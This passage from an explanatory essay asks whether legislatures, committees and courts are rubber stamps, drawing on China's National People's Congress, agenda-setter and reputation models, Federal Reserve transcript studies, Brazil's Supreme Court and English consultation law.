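| Property Law, 2007 | 2,799 | 52 | 37 | 96.9% |
| Supreme court's report, 2026 | 2,703 | 44 | 15 | 97.9% |
| Budget, 2026 | 2,745 | 11 | 6 | 99.4% |
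| Environmental code, 2026 | 2,752 | 7 | 3 | 99.6% |
| Government's report, 2026 | 2,759 | 1 | 2 | 99.9% |

The 1992 vote was on a dam on the Yangtze that would force more than a million people to move. The government had already agreed to the project in principle in January, according to Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam*, which gives the vote count. *The Three Gorges Dam in China* reports that almost a third of delegates opposed the dam or abstained, although the government had tried to suppress the debate. Yes votes still outnumbered no votes by ten to one.

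Delegates have also used votes on official reports to complain. In 1998, 40% of them disapproved of the chief prosecutor's report, amid public anger about corruption in the courts. The Los Angeles Times' *New Chinese Law to Give More Power to Congress* says their dissatisfaction helped start a purge in which thousands of police officers and judges lost their jobs. Such protests have become rare. Changhao Wei's *NPC 2026 Collecting Documents Votes* (2026) lists eleven votes from the March 2026 session. The supreme court's report was the least popular item, and only 59 of 2,762 delegates failed to support it. Wei thinks dissent has declined partly because the authorities now put more weight on loyalty when selecting delegates.

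The Standing Committee has voted down one bill. In April 1999 it considered a change to the Highway Law to let the central government replace local road tolls with a fuel tax. Tolls were an important source of income for local governments, and some members who represented local interests objected. Others feared that farmers would pay the tax on fuel for machines that never used a highway. The vote was 77 to 6, with 42 abstentions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snub for Zhu as fuel tax proposal rejected*. The bill needed 78 votes, a majority of all the committee's members, so it failed by one vote even though 93% of those who voted for or against it were in favor. The committee passed the fuel tax later that year, according to the same newspaper's *NPC drives through controversial highway tax amendments*.

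NPC Observer also counts four bills that the committee shelved indefinitely, most recently in 2017. That count leaves out an amendment that some critics said would make it harder for citizens to sue the government. The committee's leaders ended the amendment's review in August 2023, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Legislature Axes Controversial Amendment Over Litigation Against Government* (2023).

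### What happens to delegates' proposals

Any 30 delegates can jointly submit a bill, and delegates submitted an average of 465 a year between 2013 and 2022. *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (NPC Observer, 2024) reports that in 45 years only one delegate bill reached the agenda of the session at which it was introduced, a 1993 bill on preparations for the handover of Hong Kong. A former official of the Standing Committee wrote that adding new bills could introduce "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". Also, only about half of delegate bills include a draft of the proposed law.

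Specialist committees instead send the bills to the relevant ministries and Party bodies for comment, then report on them by the end of the year. The legal scholar Xing Binwen studied the reports on 10,072 bills from 1983 to 2015 and found that the bills can have an indirect influence. Some put a subject on the official legislative plan, and others require a ministry to explain each year why it has not finished a promised draft. In 2021, for instance, a delegate bill prompted a committee to draft a law protecting China's fertile black soil. But the Standing Committee based an amendment mainly on a delegate bill only once, in 2007, and that bill's lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court.

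In *Making Autocracy Work*, the political scientist Rory Truex (2016) examined a random selection of delegates' proposals from the provincial congress of Hainan, an island in the south. About half seemed to have a tangible influence on policy, and none called for political reform. In the national congress, delegates' published proposals from 2008 to 2012 tended to match the concerns of people in their provinces. Truex calls this "representation within bounds", meaning that delegates pass on complaints about everyday matters but avoid the subject of the Party's hold on power.

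They do this without having to win over voters. Delegates who kept their seats in 2013 had published 20% to 50% more proposals than otherwise similar delegates who lost theirs. Truex concludes that the regime rewards delegates for useful information. But delegates may not publish their most awkward proposals, and active delegates may have kept their seats for other reasons. The Hainan figure comes from a provincial body, not the national congress, and some successful proposals may have asked for things officials already planned to do.

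### Ministries that work through delegates

Delegates don't always speak for their provinces. In *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature*, Lü, Liu and Li (2020) collected the education bills and proposals that members of the congress and of China's main political advisory body submitted between 1983 and 2007. They argue that government agencies with different aims recruited delegates as "proxy fighters". For example, a ministry that wanted more money for schools could have sympathetic delegates propose it. They identified such coalitions in the data and found that coalition building intensified before new education laws.

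A ministry that can already lobby the Party leadership directly may still benefit from enlisting delegates who cannot force a vote. Williamson and Magaloni (2020), in *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, suggest that a large coalition shows the leaders how strongly part of the elite feels, and so may change a policy even though the leaders keep close control of the outcome. In that case the delegates matter mainly as evidence of support, like signatories to a petition.

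### Delay and amendment as evidence

Many bills are delayed or changed, which would not be expected if the legislative process were a formality from start to finish. NPC Observer's *Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018) summarises research by Truex, who found that 48% of laws missed the deadline in the official legislative plan and about 12% took more than ten years. Truex argues that laws pass when the ruling coalition is united or when a surge of public attention forces it to act, and uses the Food Safety Law of 2009 as the main example.

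These figures are good evidence that one-party governments cannot always pass laws quickly, but weaker evidence that discussion in the legislature matters. Two ministries can argue over a bill for eight years before any delegate sees it, and some deadlines may have been unrealistic from the start.

Amendments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can compare the bill submitted with the law passed. Yang and colleagues did this for 133 laws from 2008 to 2023, using an edit distance, which counts the small changes needed to turn one text into another, much as the Kendall distance counts the swaps between two rankings. Bills changed more when they had attracted Party or public attention, and less when responsibility was divided among many agencies.

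However, an edit distance weights all words equally. Replacing "may" with "must" in one clause can matter more than rewriting ten pages of definitions. The number of changes also doesn't show who asked for them. If bills that interest the Party are heavily amended, its leaders may have listened to objections, or they may have sent the drafters new instructions.

### Thirteen years and less than a minute

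The Property Law of 2007 shows how little a final vote can reveal about how a law was made. Drafting began more than 13 years earlier, and the Standing Committee first reviewed the text in December 2002. In July 2005 it published the third draft online, the first time it had done so with any bill. More than 9,600 comments arrived in 42 days, according to NPC Observer's *Highlights of Wu Bangguo's Tenure as China's Chief Lawmaker* (2024).

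In August Gong Xiantian, a law professor at Peking University, posted an open letter calling on the legislature to stop work on the law. The draft gave private property the same protection as state property. Gong argued that this violated the constitution, which calls socialist public property sacred, and would shield people who had grown rich by plundering state assets. The letter caught the legislature by surprise. Its leaders had planned to pass the law in March 2006 but dropped it from the agenda a few months before the session. Xinhua's *China promises more democracy in legislation* (2006) reports that they drew up a list of ten disputed questions, including the protection of state assets. They also held more than 100 meetings to collect opinions on the draft, according to Beijing Review (2007).

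The committee reviewed the bill again in October and December 2006. Before the December review, the committee's chairman, Wu Bangguo, defended equal protection at length to its Party members, which seems to have ended the dispute. The full congress passed the law on 16 March 2007 by 2,799 votes to 52, in a vote that took less than a minute (China Daily, 2007).

Gong's letter helped delay the law by a year, but the law kept equal protection. The wording may have changed more than the principle, since the Christian Science Monitor's *China's great leap forward on property* found that the final draft often seemed more concerned with state than private property.

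The vote could not have recorded any of this. Suppose delegates were ranking three options: the 2005 draft, the 2007 text and no law. One delegate might rank them in that order, while another reversed the first two. Their rankings are one swap apart, and that swap concerns what people had argued about for two years. Yet both would vote yes, because the final vote compared only the 2007 text with no law.

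### Bargaining within limits, or a formality

People who take the congress seriously argue that it helps with two problems of one-party government. Without competitive elections, leaders find it hard to learn what citizens want, and delegates can tell them about bad hospitals or unpaid pensions without threatening the Party. Leaders also need a way to settle disputes among ministries and provinces, and a slow legislative process gives officials time to notice what their rivals have put into a bill. Williamson and Magaloni describe a Russian case in which President Putin sent parliament a bill on tax crimes that the government had rejected. The bill eventually became law, but its time in parliament gave other officials a chance to discover, delay and amend it. On this view, successful bargaining should produce lopsided votes, and the Highway Law is a rare case in which a bill reached a vote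 too soon.

Sceptics reply that the Party controls the choice of delegates, the agenda and the timing of votes, so bargaining takes place only where Party leaders allow it. Without the congress, the same ministries could have the same arguments in a government committee. The many proposals delegates write do not prove that they have influence either, since Truex's own results suggest that delegates have a career reason to keep writing them.

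The history of the 2006 Oversight Law supports both sides, since institutions could bargain over court cases but not over the Party's control of its officials. The law took 15 years to pass after the first draft, largely because of two disputed powers. The Standing Committee had wanted legislatures to be able to correct errors in individual court cases, but the courts and prosecutors successfully resisted. Some local legislatures had also begun to evaluate officials' performance. The congress's leaders left that power out of the law because it could "potentially disrupt the current cadre-management system", through which the Party controls appointments.

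Whether the congress is a rubber stamp therefore depends on the decision. The term fits the annual vote to approve or reject bills, because nothing in the record suggests that a speech during the session could have defeated one. It is a poor description of how the content and timing of laws are decided, but in the best-documented cases the changes came from local officials, judges, ministries or a professor with a website. Laws that changed because delegates persuaded one another are much harder to find.

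The balance has also shifted. Dowdle wrote in *The Constitutional Development and Operations of the National People's Congress* that the congress had "recently shed its 'rubber-stamp' character" and become an independent force, but few would write that now. The education data end in 2007 and Truex's data on proposals end in 2012, just before Xi Jinping became president. Since then the Party has insisted more firmly on its right to instruct the Standing Committee, whose votes on politically important bills now tend to be unanimous.

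### Majorities in the German Bundestag

Predictable votes are common in democracies too. In a parliamentary system the government usually depends on a majority of members, so that majority exists before any debate begins. In *Deliberation Under Clear Majorities*, Schäfer asks whether deliberation in the German Bundestag is then "an inconsequential ritual". Schäfer interviewed about 40 members and argues that two sets of expectations guide them. They are expected to support their party and the people they represent, but they are also expected, under parliamentary procedure, to give reasons and answer objections. The balance varies from bill to bill, and Schäfer expects effects such as better coordination and learning where the procedural expectations are strong enough. The interviews record what members believe about their own behaviour, so they can't establish how many laws would have been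 different without the discussion.

If Germany's governing parties have agreed to pass a bill whatever the opposition says in the chamber, the vote is as much a formality as one in the National People's Congress. But German voters chose that majority from competing parties and can remove it at the next election. Chinese voters have no such choice at the national level, and delegates who want to keep their seats have to satisfy the Party whose bills they are voting on.

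The Bundestag also has a public opposition. Its members may persuade nobody on the government's side, but they can tell voters what is wrong with a bill and promise to repeal it. A debate that changes no votes in parliament can still affect who governs next. In China, the text of delegates' bills is not public, and critics such as Gong have to work from outside the legislature with no prospect of replacing the government.

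Committees amend bills in both Germany and China, so amendment alone does not distinguish the two legislatures. In the Bundestag, opposition parties sit on the committees and can propose changes. If the majority rejects a change, it may have to defend that decision in public. In China, the committee that revises bills weighs comments from many sources but also considers the Party leadership's views, and no rival party can publicly take up the objections the committee rejects.

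## When deliberation becomes a formality

A high approval rate alone cannot show whether a legislature or board has no influence or used its influence before the vote.

### Drafts that never reach the meeting

Suppose a ministry prepares 100 drafts a year for a committee that would reject 20 of them. The ministry anticipates 18 of the 20 rejections and withholds those drafts. The committee then sees 82 drafts and approves 80 of them, or 98%, yet it has stopped a fifth of the drafts the ministry prepared.

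The better the ministry knows the committee, the more the committee looks like a rubber stamp:

| Rejections the ministry foresees | Drafts it submits | Drafts the committee approves | Approval rate | Drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 89% | 20 |
| 18 | 82 | 80 | 98% | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 100% | 20 |

A committee that would approve anything also has a 100% approval rate. To tell it apart from the committee in the bottom row, a researcher needs to know about the drafts the ministry kept back.

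Even then, withholding drafts in anticipation of rejection shows that the members matter, but not that their discussions do. If the committee would have rejected the same 20 drafts whatever anyone said, it has real power but its meetings are a formality. But if the ministry withheld a draft because it expected one member to point out a flaw and turn the others against it, the prospect of discussion stopped the draft. Only the ministry's reasons for withholding drafts can distinguish the two cases.

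### The power to make the only offer

A proposer who can alter drafts can win approval by offering the body something only slightly better than what happens if it refuses, even if the body wants something else. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this situation in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, with an "agenda setter" who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their typical setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and needs a majority of local voters to approve it. If the voters refuse, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

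Suppose a library director asks a five-member town committee for a budget. The members' ideal budgets are €40,000, €50,000, €60,000, €70,000 and €80,000. Each member prefers amounts closer to their ideal and votes yes if indifferent. The director needs three votes, so the member who wants €60,000 decides the result.

| Budget if the committee refuses | Largest budget the director can get |
|---|---|
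| €0 | €120,000 |
| €20,000 | €100,000 |
| €40,000 | €80,000 |
| €60,000 | €60,000 |

If the deciding member's ideal budget is m and the fallback is a lower amount, s, the director can get 2m − s. A fallback of zero would close the library, so the deciding member accepts twice the budget they want. Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them, because refusing a proposal then does them less harm. Romer and Rosenthal call this consequence "seemingly perverse". Here, all five members prefer the €80,000 budget that follows from a fallback of €40,000 to the €120,000 that follows from a fallback of zero.

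Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a place to test the model. School boards there needed voters' approval to spend more than a legally set amount, which was based on the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. This fallback differed widely between districts and did not depend on current spending. The model predicts that when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, a lower fallback raises the approved budget.

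In the model, the setter knows exactly what voters want and never loses a vote. The committee's preferences limit the library's budget, but this influence can bring very little benefit, because the deciding member ends up no better off than if the committee had refused the proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal assume certainty, so discussion plays no part in their model. But suppose a debate might lower the deciding member's ideal from €60,000 to €55,000. The limit would then drop to €110,000 and a request for €120,000 would fail, so a cautious director would ask for less. The possibility of a debate can therefore change the proposal even in years when the debate changes nobody's mind.

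*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that in some circumstances a person can apparently control a group's decision through the agenda alone, by choosing which options come up and in what order. It leaves open how common those circumstances are.

### Why experts present a united front

Members may also hide their disagreement to protect their reputations. In *Is Transparency to no avail?*, Swank and Visser (2007) model a committee of experts who want to make the right decision but also to appear competent to the public. The public cannot tell for years whether a decision, such as building a new tunnel or railway, was right. In the model, competent experts always see the facts correctly and therefore agree, so open disagreement proves that at least one member is incompetent.

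Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara must decide whether to build a tunnel that will either gain €4 million or lose €16 million. Before anyone makes a forecast, the two outcomes are equally likely. Each member is competent with probability one-half, but none knows whether they are. A competent member always forecasts correctly, and an incompetent one is right half the time. If all three forecast a gain, the tunnel is worth about €3.3 million on average. If only two do, it loses €1 million on average, so the committee should build only if all three agree.

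If the committee follows this rule in private, the public can infer from a decision to build that all three agreed, and it raises its estimate of each member's competence from 50% to 64%. A decision not to build may hide a disagreement, so the estimate falls to 46%. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes build when only two of them forecast a gain, and all three will defend the decision. They cannot do so every time, because the public would then think no better of members who build than of members who don't.

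Unanimity is therefore doubly misleading, because the public sees agreement where there was none and the wish to show agreement has changed the decision. However, this conclusion depends largely on the assumption that competent people always agree. On questions where good experts often differ, a dissenter would have less to lose.

Official votes can understate disagreement. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, in which the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes but only 9% in their official decisions. Some of the gap may reflect justices who were persuaded between the two votes rather than hidden disagreement.

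### Meetings before the meeting

In Swank and Visser's model, committee members who can speak only in public report their views honestly, because saying what they think gives each of them the best chance of agreeing with competent colleagues. The committee then makes the right decision, but any disagreement damages its members' reputations.

They therefore have a reason to meet beforehand, over lunch or in a colleague's office, where nobody keeps minutes. There they can compare views, settle on a decision and agree to support it in public, so the public meeting only presents a decision they have already made. These pre-meetings have no official voting rule, so prestige, seniority or the ability to harm a colleague may determine the result.

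But members still have to keep to the deal. Suppose Anna, who cares least about her reputation, thinks the others have agreed to a wasteful tunnel. Opposing it would hurt her reputation somewhat, so she will do so only if that stops the tunnel. If approval requires unanimity, her vote is enough. Otherwise, she has to object early in the public meeting and hope that enough colleagues drop their support. The worse the tunnel, the more likely this is to work, so the others have a reason not to agree to a very bad one. As with the library director, the threat of an open argument can limit what a group decides even if the argument never happens.

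Swank and Visser see this as a point in favour of public meetings. An earlier version, *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), is more pessimistic because it considers pre-meetings that exclude some members. Those who attend may settle on a decision without hearing what the absent members know. The paper concludes that public meetings with pre-meetings are typically worse than closed meetings, though the comparison depends on how much members care about their reputations.

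### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate, provides a natural experiment on public discussion. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional banks all take part in the committee's discussion, but only twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time.

Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to prepare the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future ones. Because the change surprised members and they had not chosen it to improve their meetings, researchers can compare what they said when they thought their words were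 private with what they said when they expected publication.

The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would talk one to one beforehand and arrive with fixed positions.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether publication made members less willing to disagree. In a record of the opinions members voiced at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, they found that members disagreed with the chairman's proposals less often after the move to publication. Their 2004 working paper reports this effect for both interest rates and the committee's "bias", its signal about future policy.

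Swank and colleagues used the same data to compare 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it, leaving out 1993. The table covers voting members only.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced disagreement with the chairman | 48 | 27 |
| By governors | 17 | 5 |
| Voted against the chairman | 35 | 13 |
| By governors | 16 | 2 |
| Voiced disagreement but voted with the chairman | 27 | 16 |

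Voiced disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. The drop was largest among the governors, who worked in the same building and could easily talk beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the chairman visited governors before meetings to explain his views. Later, the governors discussed policy without the regional presidents at their own meeting, held the day before the official one. Meyer found those discussions a truer exchange of ideas than the official meeting, where people read prepared statements.

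This fits the theory of pre-meetings, but Meyer joined after the transcripts became public, so his account cannot show that publication caused the private talks to begin or increase. Swank and colleagues also treat the fall from 27 to 16 in the bottom row as a sign that speech and votes converged. But members disagreed aloud less often, and those who did were about as likely as before to vote with the chairman anyway (59% of voiced disagreements, compared with 56% earlier).

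Economic conditions could also explain part of the decline. The committee cut rates in the earlier period and mostly raised them in the later one. According to Calomiris (2020), 78% of the presidents' dissents between 1957 and 2013 favoured tighter policy, compared with 28% of the governors'. The presidents may therefore have had less reason to dissent once rates were rising. However, the governors almost stopped dissenting too, even though rising rates should have given them more to object to. From 1994 to 2013 they cast only four of the committee's 76 dissenting votes. Some governors were new, so a change in membership may have contributed.

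### Fewer questions and more statistics

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied how members talked, not just whether they agreed. They covered the same period but included only the 19 people serving when the news broke, so new appointments could not explain the results. A computer program sorted the language into 40 topics and estimated how much time each speaker spent on each topic.

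In the discussion of interest rates, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions after the change, but spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. Some of the drop in statements may be due to editing, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

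To deal with this and with changes in the economy, Hansen and colleagues also compared new and experienced members at the same meetings. Newcomers should care more about how they look in a transcript, because outsiders know less about their abilities. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, newcomers cut their statements by 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%. Their language also became more typical of people who agree with the chairman, though only by 3.5%.

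In the earlier part of each meeting, where members describe the state of the economy, newcomers responded to publication differently, by citing more data and covering topics that other members did not. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers prepare more carefully but also made them more reluctant to argue. After the change, other members, and Greenspan in particular, were more likely to take up newcomers' topics. Hansen and colleagues therefore think the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. But newcomers could influence what the chairman discussed without changing the interest rate.

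Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in agreement for the committee as a whole, which seems to conflict with the fall in voiced disagreement. However, they used a different measure, predicting agreement from the topics that members talked about, and they left out people who joined later. Their result suggests caution about how much of the fall came from individual members changing their behaviour, but it doesn't show that the earlier counts were wrong.

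Less disagreement may not have led to worse decisions. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, combined data from 1970 to 2008 with a model of what each member knew, wanted and hoped to gain in reputation. They estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, with better results in recessions and worse ones in booms. The main reason is that members who wanted to look unbiased held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates. The model defines the "right" policy, so this result depends more on assumptions than a count of dissents does.

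None of these studies shows directly whether discussion changed the interest rate. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change carries over almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. The discussion may be close to a formality, or the chair may be anticipating the other members' objections. Alan Blinder, a former Fed governor, has written that even a dominant chair sometimes shifts position to keep the support of wavering members. If the chair does this before stating a preference, the preference will match the decision because it already accounts for what the others would accept.

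### Opinions written before the hearing

The justices of Brazil's Supreme Court often disagree openly but, according to *Deciding without deliberating* (Afonso da Silva, 2013), have very little real discussion. In each case, one of the eleven justices, chosen by lot as rapporteur, prepares a summary and a proposed solution. The other ten receive only the summary before the session, and each writes an opinion without knowing what the rapporteur or any other justice thinks.

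The justices read their opinions aloud at the session, which has been televised since 2002. The rapporteur goes first, then the others from newest to longest-serving, with the chief justice last. Once six have reached the same conclusion, the remaining five have little chance of affecting the result. Justices who need more time can interrupt the session, but they use that time to think alone. The court does not produce a joint opinion either, so nobody has to reconcile the different arguments, and its decision on stem cells ran to 526 pages.

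Afonso da Silva gives a hypothetical example of what this can cost. Suppose a law permits abortion in the first 150 days of pregnancy, and the justices have different views of what the constitution allows:

| Preferred limit | Justices | Vote on the law |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 2 | uphold |
| 90 days | 4 | uphold |
| 60 days | 2 | strike down |
| No abortion | 3 | strike down |

The court upholds the law by six to five, although only two justices think 150 days is the right limit. A limit of 90 days would beat 150 days by nine votes to two and also beat every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner. The court could have adopted it by interpreting the law more narrowly, but the justices who preferred 90 days did not know how many colleagues would support them.

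In this example, the justices could find the 90-day limit without persuading one another, by circulating their rankings or voting on more than two options. The stronger case for discussion is that it could produce an argument or a solution that none of them had thought of alone. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, recalled that some rapporteurs there changed their own proposals after hearing their colleagues in the court's private deliberations.

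Television probably makes this harder in Brazil, because a justice who has just read an opinion to the whole country would have to retract it in front of the same audience. Afonso da Silva cites psychological research in which people who had committed themselves publicly were less open to counterarguments. But the article describes the court's rules and practices as of 2013 and does not measure how often justices changed their minds, so it does not show how large any effect of television is.

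Members of both institutions speak mainly to an outside audience, but they responded to publicity in opposite ways. At the Federal Reserve, it seems to have encouraged members to agree with the chairman, whereas the Brazilian justices use it to display their individual views. One likely reason is that the public expects a central bank to present a united view but admires independence in judges.

Thomas Gehring and Michael Kerler argue that having one body propose and another approve encourages participants to give reasons, because a proposer with no vote on the final decision has to convince someone who has one. This seems to contradict Romer and Rosenthal, whose agenda setter exploits the same division. The difference may depend on what happens if the proposal is refused. A library director has no need to explain the budget if refusing it would close the library, but needs good arguments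 if the approving body can comfortably refuse it or send it back with questions.

### Consultations after the decision

Public authorities often have to consult people who have no vote at all. A council that has already decided to close a library can still send out a questionnaire and thank everyone for replying. English courts try to prevent this with the Gunning principles, which take their name from a 1985 case about Brent council's plans for its schools. They require an authority to:

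- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- give enough reasons for people to understand the proposals and respond intelligently;
- allow enough time for them to do so;
- take the responses into account conscientiously when it makes the decision.

A proposal can still be at a "formative" stage even if the authority does not have an open mind about everything. In a 2006 case about taxi licences in Watford, the High Court distinguished between a preferred option and a decision in principle. A council may consult on an option it already favours, but it may not commit itself to a policy and then consult only about the timing and details.

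The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, in a case against Haringey council in London. The government had cut funding for council tax support, and Haringey proposed to pass the shortfall on to the residents who received the support. Its consultation documents implied this was unavoidable. They did not explain that the council could instead have raised council tax, cut services or used its reserves, or why it had rejected those options. The court ruled the consultation unlawful, since people could not respond sensibly without knowing about the alternatives. But it did not order a new one, because the scheme had been running for so long.

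A court can check whether an authority gave people a fair chance to influence its decision, but a fair process may still have no effect. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the British government had not properly consulted the public before supporting new nuclear power stations. The government held another consultation and reached the same decision in 2008. It may have considered the responses carefully and found them unconvincing, or it may never have intended to change its mind, and the result alone doesn't show which.

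Since 2015, English courts have also normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, though judges can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. A similar test defines rubber-stamping, but here a finding that the outcome would have been much the same can protect the authority. The more firmly a council had made up its mind, the easier it is to argue that a proper consultation would have changed nothing.

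### A practical test for rubber-stamping

Researchers can collect four kinds of evidence about whether a body is a rubber stamp, each of which leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Members' private rankings before and after | Whether members changed their minds, and whether their votes match their private views | Why they changed, or what they would have decided after hearing something else |
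| A control group that does not deliberate | How much would have changed without the meeting | Which part of the meeting mattered, or whether other arguments would have changed the result |
| Drafts from before and after the process | Whether the proposal changed on its way to the vote | Who caused the change, or which ideas the proposer never wrote down |
| Different arguments or evidence for comparable groups | Whether the decision depends on what members hear | How members would respond to arguments that nobody tried |

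If researchers collect private rankings just before the official meeting, they will miss any change that happened in earlier informal conversations. They need a ranking from before members start to confer, and a record of who spoke to whom. The rankings also need to be secret, since members who fear for their seats or reputations will otherwise report the views they express in public.

Drafts are most useful when researchers can link changes in them to something the proposer learned about the body. Suppose a strict new member joins the committee, and the ministry withdraws three drafts before that member speaks. The ministry is probably anticipating an objection. If it changes the drafts only after the member explains what is wrong with them, discussion is a better explanation. Interviews with the officials who wrote the drafts could help, though officials may prefer to say that they were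 responding to the discussion.

The only direct test for rubber-stamping is to vary the arguments or evidence a group hears. Suppose 60 town committees are each about to approve a similar playground contract. Researchers randomly choose 30 to hear, before they vote, from an engineer who has found a serious fault in the design. The other 30 take a provisional vote first and hear from the engineer before the vote becomes final. If only 12 committees in the first group approve the contract, compared with 29 in the second group's provisional vote, the committees are not rubber stamps on this question.

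If all 60 approve the contract, the private rankings are needed to interpret the result. They may show that members stopped favouring the contract after hearing the engineer but voted for it anyway, which would be strong evidence that deliberation was a formality. If the engineer convinced nobody, the argument may have been too weak, and researchers should try a better one. Even 30 approvals out of 30 are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 10%.

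Researchers who study a single legislature or court cannot assign its members to different groups, but they can sometimes vary what the members hear from one decision to the next. A board, for example, could choose at random which proposals a director must argue against. Existing procedures may also provide this variation. Brazil's Supreme Court chooses rapporteurs by lot, so similar cases begin with opinions from different justices. Researchers could test whether the other ten justices vote differently depending on whose opinion they hear first. If they don't, the order of reading makes no difference, but the justices might still respond to a colleague's draft if they received it before writing their own.
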